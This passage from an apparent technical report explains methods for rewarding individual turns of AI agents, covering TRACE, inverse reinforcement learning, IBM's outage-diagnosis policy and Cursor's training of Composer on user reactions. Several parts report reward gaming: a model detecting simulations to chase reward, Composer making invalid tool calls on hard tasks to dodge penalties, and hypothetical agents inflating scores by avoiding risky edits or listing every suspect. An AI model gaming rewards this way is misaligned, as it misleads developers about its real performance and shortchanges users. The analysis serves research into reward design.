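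The averaging may also work less well in a company, because it relies on different attempts reaching exactly the same situation. That happens often in a game with a few rooms and fixed replies, but two log searches during an outage rarely return the same text. If no situation recurs, each average covers a single attempt, and every turn gets that attempt's result. The process reward model can then distinguish between turns only by generalising from similar situations, and it can get the differences wrong. In one of Choudhury's runs, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its predicted score kept rising.

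Xi and colleagues instead train the process reward model partly on its own predictions. Suppose it gives the outage agent a 0.7 chance of success after turn 6 and 0.2 after turn 7. The drop suggests that 0.7 was too high, so the program lowers the training target for turn 6. Only the last turn's target comes from the actual result, and repeated training carries that information back to earlier turns. This method needs no extra runs, but a wrong prediction late in the task can spread backwards too. The model also learns to predict how the chance of success changes from one turn to the next, so it rewards progress as well as a promising position.

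These scores were used mainly to guide a search. At each turn, the program kept the most promising partial attempts, tried several next actions from each and scored the results. In the largest search, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It scored 57.0% when the scoring model was trained only to score whole attempts, and a model trained only to imitate examples scored 46.0% without search. On TextCraft, a game about crafting items, the search reached 56.7% with the step scores and 43.3% with the scores for whole attempts.

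Such a search suits simulators, where the program can discard a bad attempt without consequences. A live support agent cannot try eight refunds and undo all but the best. Choudhury considers this kind of search impractical for agents in general, because nobody can list in advance the situations an action might lead to.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, doubt that a single turn is the right unit to reward. They argue that labels from continuations or from GPT-4 are noisy, and that one sub-goal often takes several turns. In their method, GPT-4o divides each trajectory into segments, such as finding the failing service and then what changed in it. A model learns to score the segments so that the scores add up to the final result. The method then uses a model that sees the rest of the trajectory to estimate how likely each segment's actions were. Segments get more weight when their actions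 are more likely under this hindsight estimate than they were under the agent's own probabilities at the time.

This method needs only a final score for each attempt, and Lu and colleagues tested it on household and shopping agents. But different segment scores can add up to the same final score. A final score of 1, for example, could be 0.9 plus 0.1 or 0.1 plus 0.9. The model can distinguish these possibilities only by comparing attempts that succeed in one segment and fail in another. If two segments always occur together, it is impossible to determine from the records which of them mattered.

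### How predictable the right answer becomes

All these process reward models use a learned model to judge each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this loses the advantage that made verifiers popular, since a program's check is harder to exploit than a model's judgment. The paper proposes programs that check whether each step produces the right type of result. Such a check can confirm that a search returned a list of customers, but not that they are the customers the merchant wanted.

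Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison found a way to score turns without training a scorer. Their method is called *TRACE*, though it is unrelated to the data-analysis method of the same name described earlier. It assumes that somebody already knows the right answer to each training task. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the untrained agent reads the record so far, and the program calculates how likely this copy would be to write the right answer next. A tool call earns a reward if its result makes the right answer more predictable. The calculation is

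$$d_k=\varepsilon-\frac{\log P(y\mid S_k)}{n},\qquad \delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Here $S_k$ is the record after $k$ tool calls, $y$ is the right answer, $n$ is its length in tokens, $P$ is the probability that the frozen model would write $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.1 in training. The value $d_k$ works like a distance from the answer, and $\delta_k$ is the reward for the next tool call. Halving the distance earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the agent is far from the answer or close to it.

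For the checkout incident, the right answer might be "payment service connection limit", and the distances might develop as follows.

| Tool call | Distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 4.0 | – |
| Opens an unrelated network graph | 4.0 | 0 |
| Reads the payment service's response times | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Lists recent changes by title | 2.0 | 0 |
| Opens the configuration change | 0.5 | 1.39 |

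The rewards add up to 2.08, which is log(4.0/0.5). As with the potentials of Ng and colleagues, every value between the first and the last cancels out of the sum (it "telescopes"), so an agent can't collect extra reward by searching in circles. If it opens a misleading document and the distance rises from 2.0 to 4.0, it loses 0.69, which it gets back when the distance falls to 2.0 again.

However, the rewards do not have the same guarantee, because the potential does not return to a fixed value at the end of every attempt. The total reward depends on how predictable the answer has become, so a failed attempt that uncovered good evidence receives more than one that found nothing, as the researchers intended.

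The table wrongly gives no reward for listing the recent changes, although the agent could not have opened the right change without doing so. In training, the program therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own reward and the rewards for the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If the call after the configuration change adds nothing, listing the changes earns about 0.45 and opening the right one about 0.57. The cancellation is then no longer exact. The program also adds the usual GRPO advantage for the final result, with a weight of 1, compared with 0.2 for the turn rewards.

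The researchers trained two Qwen3 models to answer difficult questions by searching, opening and reading documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The table shows their percentage accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and their average across BrowseComp-Plus and three tests on the open web.

| Model and test | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Outcome and turn rewards |
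|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4B, average of four tests | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30B, average of four tests | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The last two columns give a much cleaner comparison than Amity's, because the model, tasks, tools and final reward were the same in both. The turn rewards helped both models on all four tests, but the outcome reward alone accounted for about four fifths of the improvement on BrowseComp-Plus. Each controlled comparison used a single training run, so a gap of one or two points means little.

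The benefit also depended on the settings. Spreading credit over a longer stretch of later calls lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28.9%, below the 30.0% it reached with no turn rewards. With the heaviest weight on the turn rewards, its accuracy was 31.1%. People still have to choose these settings, although they don't have to score each turn.

The method can introduce errors of its own, because an answer can be predictable without being justified. If the outage agent listed all forty components in a search query, the right name might become easier to predict even though the agent had learned nothing. A correct diagnosis could also seem far from the official answer if it was worded unexpectedly. The outcome reward limits the harm from these errors only if it can detect them.

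A company can use this method for its outage agent if it injects the faults itself, because each task then has a short, known answer. The method is less suitable for a coding agent, because many different patches can fix the same bug. The researchers say it's unclear whether the probability of one particular patch would reliably measure progress, and they leave open-ended tasks to later research.

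### Learning from experts' records

A company without a reliable check or a known answer may still have records of its best people at work. Inverse reinforcement learning can turn these into step scores by alternating between two kinds of training. First, the agent attempts the same tasks as the experts, and a scoring model learns to give high scores to the experts' steps and low scores to the agent's. Then the agent trains to raise its scores, makes new attempts, and the scoring model has to find the differences that remain. In symbols,

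$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R_\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[R_\phi]$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the learned reward, $\phi$ are the parameters of the scoring model and $\theta$ are those of the agent.

Suppose experts always read the list of recent changes during an outage and the agent never does. The scoring model learns to reward reading the list, and the agent soon does so every time. In the next round, reading the list no longer distinguishes the agent from the experts, so the scoring model may learn to reward something else experts do, such as comparing the time of each change with the time of the first error. But if experts also write shorter notes, it may equally learn to reward short notes, since nothing in the records shows that length is irrelevant.

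Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the learned reward from separating good and bad examples by style alone. They count the agent's own solution as a good example if its final answer matches the expert's, and they create bad examples by inserting errors into expert solutions. The method still relies on an outcome check, because it compares final answers with an expert's, although they describe it as free of external verifiers. That comparison is easy when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, but hard when the task is a support conversation.

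The experiments covered three small models on school mathematics, medical questions and general science. In seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, the learned reward produced better results than imitating the expert solutions. The version that scored only the end of a solution was usually the best, and the one that scored every token was the least stable. For one 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, accuracy was 85.8% with the score at the end, 70.1% with imitation and 38.4% with a score for every token. In some runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy didn't.

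The token-level scores did carry some information about where errors were. On solutions with one inserted error, the largest drop in another model's scores came within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. For training, however, Fanconi and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole solution and gave every token the same advantage. The poor result therefore shows that an average of many noisy scores can be a bad reward, but it provides little evidence about using the scores to assign credit to single steps.

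Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, also found the alternating training unstable. Their expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which supplied four solutions for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. To steady the training, they added the agent's successful solutions to the expert examples and used only its failures as bad examples. Their main experiments also kept an outcome reward and gave the learned reward only 5% or 10% of the outcome reward's weight.

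With this mixture, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% on mathematics and 39.8% on coding, compared with 38.4% and 35.5% with the outcome reward alone. Training took about 1.4 times as long. In a separate test, a fresh copy of the original model trained on mathematics using only the finished scoring model, with no outcome reward. It did about as well as a copy trained on checked answers. A company might therefore use outcome checks where it has them and the resulting scoring model where it doesn't. But Wu and colleagues leave agents to future work, and neither study tested models that use tools.

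Choudhury did test the idea on an agent, in the same household game. The expert was a larger model that succeeded in 91.0% of games and supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The scoring model received no outcome reward. It learned to predict the total future reward $Q$ after each action, and the reward for a single turn follows from the difference between successive predictions:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

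where $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the action the current agent would take there and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After two rounds, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of unseen games, while imitation of the same demonstrations reached only 63.4%. Choudhury's explanation is that an imitator has trouble recovering once it leaves the expert's path, whereas this agent practises in the game and can learn to correct its mistakes.

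This is the best evidence here that demonstrations can replace an outcome reward for an agent, but the demonstrations were unusually good and plentiful. Buyers in China pay about $1,500 for a record of a complete piece of work, so 10,000 such records would cost about $15 million. The method also treats everything the expert does as right and everything the agent does as wrong. If experts habitually restart a service before looking at its logs, the scoring model will reward that too.

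Records of good work can also serve as an answer key for single turns. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) split recorded conversations with tool calls, some from airline and retail tasks, at each of the assistant's replies. They asked five language models what to do at each point and used a fixed rule to compare the models' calls with the recorded one. The rule gives partial credit for matching arguments but 0 for a different number of calls, so a model gets no credit if it takes two calls to reach the same result that the record reaches in one.

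Li and colleagues first trained a model to predict these scores, but it only learned to imitate their distribution and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They got better results by training it to choose the better of two calls. Choudhury compared absolute scores with rankings in the household game and found no clear difference, though few situations offered several actions to rank. IBM's incident diagnosis agent also learned from rankings, but these ranked whole trajectories instead of single calls.

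## IBM's incident diagnosis agent: a reward inferred from ranked records

Judging which of two trajectories is better is easier than scoring every turn. Yang and colleagues at IBM used this to build a reward for outage diagnosis. They ranked whole trajectories, then searched for per-turn rewards that would explain the ranking. They published the system in March 2026 and argued that companies should get their rewards this way.

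### The argument and its missing premise

Yang and colleagues argue that a company should estimate the reward from trajectories it already has, because data are scarce, checkable rewards are rare, step-by-step labels are expensive, and hand-written rewards are expensive and easy to get wrong.

The grid experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the premise about hand-written rewards, but the conclusion also depends on being able to tell which trajectories were good. IBM's trajectories came from language models that often failed, and Yang and colleagues wanted to improve on those models instead of copying them. They therefore chose contrastive IRL, which needs only a ranking of the trajectories, though someone still has to supply that ranking.

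The shortage of data also led them to leave the language model unchanged. They use the estimated reward to train a small, separate policy (a rule for choosing the next action) that steers the language model while it works on an outage.

### Outages with known answers

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the public benchmark that supplied the outages. It runs test applications on Kubernetes, software that manages an application's components across a group of computers. The benchmark breaks something on purpose, and an agent has to find the cause. IBM modelled the scenarios on incidents in its own cloud products, and agents at the time resolved only 11.4% of the scenarios. For each one, the benchmark includes the path along which the fault spread, the components on that path and the conditions that describe the fault.

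*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that IBM steers, called Explanations over Graphs (EoG). An ordinary program keeps a map of the dependencies between components and a queue of components to examine. The language model examines one component at a time and labels it as the origin of the problem, a symptom, healthy or undecided. If a label changes, the program puts the neighbouring components back in the queue.

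In one example, a flash sale sends extra traffic through a chain of services until the database at the end runs out of memory. The database looks like the cause, and a simpler agent would stop there. EoG detects that requests to the database are 30% above normal, relabels the database as a symptom and traces the problem back to the sale. An engineer who trusted the first diagnosis would restart the database, and its memory would soon fill up again.

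The order of investigation can greatly affect diagnosis. Jha and colleagues rearranged the investigations of freely planning agents so that the paths from symptoms to the root cause came first. The agents received no new information, but the share of outages they diagnosed correctly in most attempts rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. This rearrangement requires knowing the root cause in advance, but a policy that has learned from past outages might approximate it, and IBM's policy is meant to do so. The policy probably helps EoG less than it would help a freely planning agent, because EoG already revises its early mistakes.

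### From text to states and actions

Trajectories are mostly text, and 819 are far too few to learn a reward for every possible text. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce each turn to a state and an action. The action is the component the agent examines next. The state is the agent's current assessment of every component (2 for a primary failure, 1 for a cascading failure, 0 for normal). Mistral Medium, a language model, extracts these assessments from the agent's notes, using a fixed list of permitted names.

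In the checkout incident, the shop might have six components: the shop front, checkout, payment, the database, the cart and email. If the agent blames payment for the errors in checkout and the shop front, the state is (1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0). If it looks at the database next, the action is "database".

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of this scheme.

| Design | What it records | Main limitation |
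|---|---|---|
| Name-based | An opinion of each named component | Useless for an application with other components |
| Name-type-based | The same, but with separate entries for, say, the payment service and the payment pod that runs it | Many more entries to learn from the same records |
| Topology-based | Distances on the dependency map, such as how far the next component is from the suspected cause | Treats different components at the same distances as identical |

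The number of states is now finite but still large. An application with 20 components has about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) name-based states, but IBM's records contain only 12,079 turns, so a neural network must estimate the reward for most states from similar ones. The topology-based design is much more compact because it describes a state by two distances and an action by four.

Discarding the text prevents the reward from favouring short notes or other features of style. But it also means that if two agents examine the database in the same state, both turns earn the same reward, even if one agent is careless and misses the decisive log line that the other notices.

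The actions also omit whether the agent checked its conclusion, so a policy that only chooses the next component can do little to prevent incorrect verification. IBM and UC Berkeley annotated 310 ITBench trajectories from three models and found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure.

### Ranking the trajectories

An LLM judge compares the agent's diagnosis with the stored answer and gives two scores. The root-cause score is 100 if the agent named the right component and 0 otherwise. The fault-path score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent reconstructed how the fault spread. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's answer that is right) and recall (the share of the true path that the agent found).

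Yang and colleagues considered ranking trajectories by the fault-path score alone or by the average of both scores, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the fault in the checkout incident spread from the configuration change to payment, then to checkout and the shop front, and the judge counts components. Agent A names the configuration change as the cause and lists three of the four components on the path, plus the cart, which was not involved. Its precision and recall are both 75%, so its fault-path score is 75. Agent B wrongly blames payment but lists only payment, checkout and the shop front. Its precision is 100% and its recall 75%, so its fault-path score is 86. B therefore ranks higher on the fault-path score alone, but A ranks higher on the average of both scores, by 87.5 to 43.

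The policy that Yang and colleagues chose for their main tests used both scores, and they found it valuable to include the logic of a diagnosis as well as its success. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) supports this. It tested eleven language models on a benchmark of 754 faults and found that agents can name the right component and type of fault without completing the chain of evidence.

### Learning a reward from pairs

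The next step uses a method called T-REX, from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Adding up these rewards over a trajectory $\tau$ gives its total, $R(\tau)$. For a pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the method turns the two totals into a probability that $\tau_j$ is better:

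$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp R(\tau_j)}{\exp R(\tau_i)+\exp R(\tau_j)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)$$

Training adjusts the network to minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Suppose the better trajectory has a total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1. The probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the network reversed the totals, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05.

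The ranking covers whole trajectories, but the method can still learn about single turns because the loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. If both agents start by examining checkout in the same state, that turn adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. If the better agent then opens the configuration change and the worse one looks at the email service, the network can reduce the loss by giving the first choice a higher reward. The 819 trajectories can form up to 334,971 pairs for comparison, although these pairs overlap heavily.

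Brown and colleagues point out that demonstrations alone can't rule out a reward of zero for everything, because any set of demonstrations looks optimal under it. Ranking one demonstration above another is enough to rule it out. In their tests, an agent trained on the learned reward beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games.

However, several rewards can fit the same ranked records, and some may have nothing to do with good choices. Suppose the better agent took 10 turns and the worse one took 15. A reward of −0.2 per turn gives them totals of −2 and −3. The gap is 1, so the loss is again 0.31, but this reward doesn't indicate which component to examine. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by comparing excerpts of equal length, while the loss in IBM's paper adds up rewards over whole trajectories.

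Six language models, from the small Granite 3.2 8B to GPT-4o and o4-mini, produced the trajectories, and differences in their ability may also distort the learned reward. A stronger model may succeed because it reads the evidence better, but the reward can assign credit only to the components the model visited. Yang and colleagues also do not state whether both trajectories in a pair had to come from the same outage. If not, the reward may partly reflect which outages were easy to diagnose.

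### From a reward to advice

With rewards for every turn in the records, Yang and colleagues could train a policy without running the agent again. They used conservative Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward, $Q$, after each action.

Learning only from records makes it hard to estimate the value of actions that no recorded agent tried. If none examined the email service while payment looked faulty, for example, the estimate for that action is little more than a guess. An ordinary learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose actions it has overestimated. An agent practising in a simulator would try the email service and correct the estimate, but a learner limited to records can't do this. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the records. The resulting policy can combine good choices from different trajectories,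 but it will seldom recommend something that no agent tried.

Yang and colleagues produced many candidate policies by using different states, rewards and settings. To choose between them, they estimated from other records how much reward each policy would collect. The chosen policy was among the top three in 87.5% of these offline comparisons. These estimates take the reward as given, so they help find a policy that suits the reward but cannot show that the reward is wrong.

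The policy can influence the agent in three ways:

- **Suggesting:** the program adds highly rated components to the prompt and tells the agent to lean towards them if they appear in the evidence.
- **Pruning:** the program removes low-rated components before they enter the queue.
- **Reordering:** the program moves highly rated components to the front of the queue.

A flawed reward does less damage in this role than in GRPO training. The language model's parameters stay fixed, so the model cannot gradually learn to exploit the reward as Shopify's agent did. Bad advice can still waste turns, but pruning carries the greatest risk because it can remove the true cause from the investigation even when the language model has not ruled it out.

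### What the experiment found

The 819 training trajectories covered 12 outages. Yang and colleagues tested the system on six others, with 15 attempts at each. Four of the six were customised failures, a category with only one example in the training set, so the test required some generalisation. The agent always ran on Mistral Medium, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results.

All three kinds of advice significantly improved on the unaided agent with the name-type-based and topology-based designs. The name-based design also scored higher than the unaided agent, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Reordering had the best average of the three, and combining them brought no consistent benefit.

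The advice required fairly little extra computation. An unaided diagnosis used about 439,000 input tokens and took 841 seconds. Pruning with the topology-based design reduced this to 305,000 tokens and 778 seconds. Suggestions with the name-type-based design used the most tokens, 601,000, or 37% more than the unaided agent.

Running fifteen attempts per outage reduces the influence of luck on each result, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform on outages other than the six tested. Yang and colleagues also used a lenient measure of success, Pass@3, which counts an outage as solved if at least one of three attempts finds the cause. An agent that finds the cause in 40% of attempts would pass this test 78% of the time, but it would be right in at least two of three attempts only 35% of the time.

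Jha and colleagues had explained two months earlier why this matters for outages. A programmer can test three patches and keep the one that works, but an engineer with three diagnoses has to attempt a repair to find out which is right, and a wrong repair can make the outage worse. They therefore preferred to count an outage as solved only if most attempts succeed. Freely planning agents scored 14 to 32 points lower on this measure than on the lenient one. The gap was smaller for EoG, at about 11 points with Mistral Large. Several researchers worked on both papers, but the later one reports only the lenient measure.

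Yang and colleagues also applied the policies, without retraining, to failures caused by faulty code. All three designs beat the unaided agent, and the topology-based one had the best average. This is evidence that the advice doesn't depend on one type of fault. But the code faults occurred in the same application, so the map of components was familiar. The topology-based design should be most valuable in a different application, where the name-based one cannot work, but they did not test that. They did show that the approach also helps a ReAct agent, a common type that plans freely.

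### Do better models still need the advice?

Yang and colleagues tested small, medium and large language models from Mistral and from Meta's Llama series, and the medium models benefited most from the advice. The researchers suggest that small models can't make full use of it and that large models already do well without it.

That explanation is plausible but not well established. The large Mistral model dates from July 2024, ten months before Mistral Medium, so it is not necessarily the better model. The researchers also used Mistral Medium for their main tests and to extract the states, which may have tuned the system to that model.

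Steering an agent's investigation may help less with newer models. EoG with GPT-5.1 and no learned policy found the right component in most attempts for 88.6% of 35 ITBench scenarios, so a company might gain more from a better model than from a learned reward. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 90 outages from eight sources. It compared five published diagnosis agents, whose designers had prescribed much of the investigation, with three simple set-ups that let the model decide how to proceed. With three mid-priced models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, the simple set-ups ranked a true cause first in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for the published agents.

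The records showed that when a program decides what to read, it can skip the decisive evidence. One published agent could follow only built-in procedures, so it never read the logs if its procedure had no step for them. Pruning could cause the same kind of failure in IBM's system, whereas a suggestion lets the model choose what to read.

Bi and colleagues' result conflicts with the earlier finding that structure helps, but it does not refute EoG or IBM's learned policy, because they tested neither. In the earlier study, Jha and colleagues built their freely planning agent on OpenAI's Codex, and with GPT-5.1 it was right in most attempts for only 11.4% of scenarios. In the later study, Codex with newer models was the best method. The outages and instructions differed, but better models probably explain much of the difference. Even in the earlier study, a freely planning agent with Gemini 3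 Flash reached 74.3%, compared with 94.3% for EoG.

Agents can still improve at diagnosing incidents. In May 2026, the best model in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. The test gives no credit if an agent misses any root cause, and takes points off for false ones. Longer investigations did not lead to higher scores. GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% with an average of 83. Better advice on where to look and when to stop could therefore still help.

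### What the sparse reward was missing

Yang and colleagues compared the learned reward with a sparse final reward, imitation and no advice. Policies trained on the learned reward had the best average ranks, while the other three approaches often ranked close together. Yang and colleagues concluded that the inferred per-turn rewards provide a more informative learning signal.

However, the policies differed in more than whether they had per-turn rewards.

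| Training | Judge's scores behind the reward | What the policy learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Fault path, alone or with root cause | An inferred value for every turn |
| Sparse reward | Root cause only | 100 or 0 at the end |
| Imitation | None | The recorded choices |

Suppose two agents both name the wrong cause. One reconstructed most of the fault path and has a fault-path score of 86, while the other went wrong from the start and has a score of 20. The sparse reward gives both 0. The ranking puts the first above the second, so the pair can help train the learned reward. This extra information comes from the judge and the stored answer, and a sparse reward could have used it too.

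A fair test would give the sparse policy the average of both scores as its final reward. If the learned reward still did better, its advantage would have to come from spreading the credit over the turns. Yang and colleagues mention judge scores as a possible final reward, but the sparse policies in this comparison used only the root-cause score. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward worked better than a sparse reward with less information, but not how much inferring the reward contributed.

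The comparison also used ranks, which do not show how large the differences were. With four methods and six outages, the average ranks of two methods must differ by about 1.9 places for the test to count the difference as significant, so a method that came first on every outage would significantly beat only methods with an average rank of about 2.9 or worse.

### How much manual design remains

Yang and colleagues say their approach estimates a reward without constructing it by hand. This is partly right, because nobody had to label 12,079 turns or decide how much checking the database was worth. The judge needed the true fault path for only 12 outages. Even if each path took a day to establish, that would be far less work than labelling every turn.

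But people made several decisions that shape the reward. They chose what the states record, which affected the results: those for one of the three designs were not statistically significant. Adding features to the topology-based design improved accuracy overall but made the results vary more. People also chose which scores determine the ranking, and the example of agents A and B shows that this choice can reverse the ranking. A hand-built reward involves similar choices, but they are easier to see because the designer has to write down a number.

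The stored answers also depend on people's judgements about what counts as a correct diagnosis. Some ITBench outages come from a tool that injects faults, and the records may contain traces of it. Artificial Analysis and IBM report that models that investigate for too long tend to name this tool as a cause. This is literally true, but it is an error under the stored answer because the benchmark is meant to test the diagnosis of ordinary faults.

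In IBM's test systems, identifying the true fault path takes almost no extra work once the fault has been injected. The premise that checkable rewards are rare therefore doesn't hold in the experiment meant to support the argument. In a live system, engineers would have to establish the path after the outage, but many companies already do this in reports on serious incidents. The method needs only those reports and the agent's records. It doesn't need to recreate the outage, as methods that restart an agent from the middle of a task do. This makes it more practical for real incidents than most ways of scoring turns, but Yang and colleagues have not tried it on any real incidents.

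A company could also rank trajectories without a stored answer. Brown and colleagues ranked simulated robots' trajectories by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. In most cases the results were comparable to those with correct rankings. A company might rank trajectories by the version of its agent that produced them. The reward would then favour whatever changed between versions, including changes that did not improve the diagnosis.

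### Nobody compared the learned reward with a true one

IBM has only indirect evidence for the learned reward. The policy trained on it led to better diagnoses, so the reward must have contained something useful. IBM reports no experiment that tests whether the reward ranks trajectories as the true objective would. One way to check would be to invent a reward for a small simulated application, rank trajectories by it, and see whether the method recovers that reward from the rankings.

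Brown and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because Atari games have scores. They hid the score from the network and later compared it with the learned reward, including on trajectories much better than any in training. The two agreed well in five of the eight games. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

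The game Q\*bert is the most instructive for IBM because it shows that an agent can get good results from a largely wrong reward. The learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the agent scored 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. This was luck, and a company could not count on it after changing the application or model.

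### Can rankings tolerate a noisy judge?

Yang and colleagues answer doubts about the judge by arguing that its scores need not be precise, because the method uses only the order of the scores. They also cite Brown and colleagues' finding that T-REX is robust to noise.

The cited experiment supports this for one kind of noise. Brown and colleagues took correctly ranked trajectories of a simulated hopping robot and randomly swapped adjacent ones. The method performed well until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order.

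The loss formula suggests why. If one trajectory is always better but the judge reverses 15% of such pairs at random, the loss is smallest when the probability is 0.85, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, between the totals. The errors make the gap smaller, but with enough data the better trajectory keeps the higher total as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

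More data will not cancel systematic errors. Suppose the judge is right about most pairs but always prefers the agent that lists more suspects. Its errors would then all favor longer lists. IBM's states record how many components the agent considers faulty, so the network could learn to reward long lists of suspects even if fewer than 15% of all pairs were wrong.

Brown and colleagues' test with human rankings shows how little we can learn from that share. They asked six online workers to compare each pair of game videos and used the most common answer. The table shows four of the eight games.

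| Game | Pairs in the right order | Best demonstration | Score with correct rankings | Score with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |

With human rankings, the agent still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It succeeded at Beam Rider even though the workers put only 63.0% of pairs in the right order, but its performance on Pong got worse with 79.6% ordered correctly. The results probably depended on which pairs the workers got wrong as well as how many.

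The judging task is easier for IBM's judge than for those workers, or for Shopify's judge before calibration, because IBM's judge can compare each diagnosis with a stored answer. Checking whether an agent named the right component is simple, so the headline results are probably reliable in this respect. Scoring a fault path is more error-prone, for instance when an agent describes the right sequence in unexpected words. The learned reward depends on that score, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often the judge's rankings agree with an engineer's.

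## Cursor's coding agent: a reward inferred from what users do

IBM's reward depended on an LLM judge and a stored answer for each outage. A company whose agent already has many users can instead observe what they do with its work. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, does this with Composer, its own coding model. When a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, for example, it reads files, runs commands and edits the code. The edit was probably good if the programmer keeps it and moves on, but probably not if they delete it or paste in an error message.

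*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes how Cursor turns such reactions into a reward. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company that August, and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### A new model every five hours

Developers usually train coding agents on simulated tasks. They can simulate a programmer's computer fairly easily, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, and a language model that plays the user makes mistakes. Training on real use avoids this problem and leaves no simulation for the agent to detect. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulation and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

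Each cycle of real-time RL starts with the version of Composer currently in use. The editor records how users respond to it, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of tests, including tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If it finds no significant regressions, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

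The speed matters because training on users' reactions to an older version of the model could keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

Training on real use also gives the agent only one attempt at each request, whereas in simulation it can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task for GRPO to compare. If a user rejects the result, it is hard to tell whether the agent did badly or the request was difficult. This makes the signal noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. The model also has to be good already, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulations first.

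Cassano declined to describe Composer's main reward, and said only that real-time RL uses signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's work. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two such signals, which Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. One is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. The other comes from a language model that reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied.

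### What the A/B test leaves open

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical way to get each result without doing better work.

| Measure | Change | Possible cause other than better work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% | The agent avoids edits that users might reject |
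| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Dissatisfied users leave without replying |
| Latency | −10.3% | The agent does less for each request |

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80 of them, including four of the ten riskiest. If the agent stops attempting those ten, users keep 76 of 90 edits. The share they keep rises from 80% to 84.4%, but they get four fewer useful edits.

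Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margin of error or the original rates. They also don't compare real-time RL with an equal amount of extra training in simulations, so the results don't show that learning from users was the better use of computing time. If the reward used the same signals as the test, the test mainly confirms that training raised the signals it targeted. Even so, a gain with real users is stronger evidence than Amity or Meituan offered for their agents, since both relied on simulated customers.

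### Broken calls on hard tasks

At first, Cursor removed examples from its training data if they contained an invalid tool call, such as one with a missing argument. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward when it did so.

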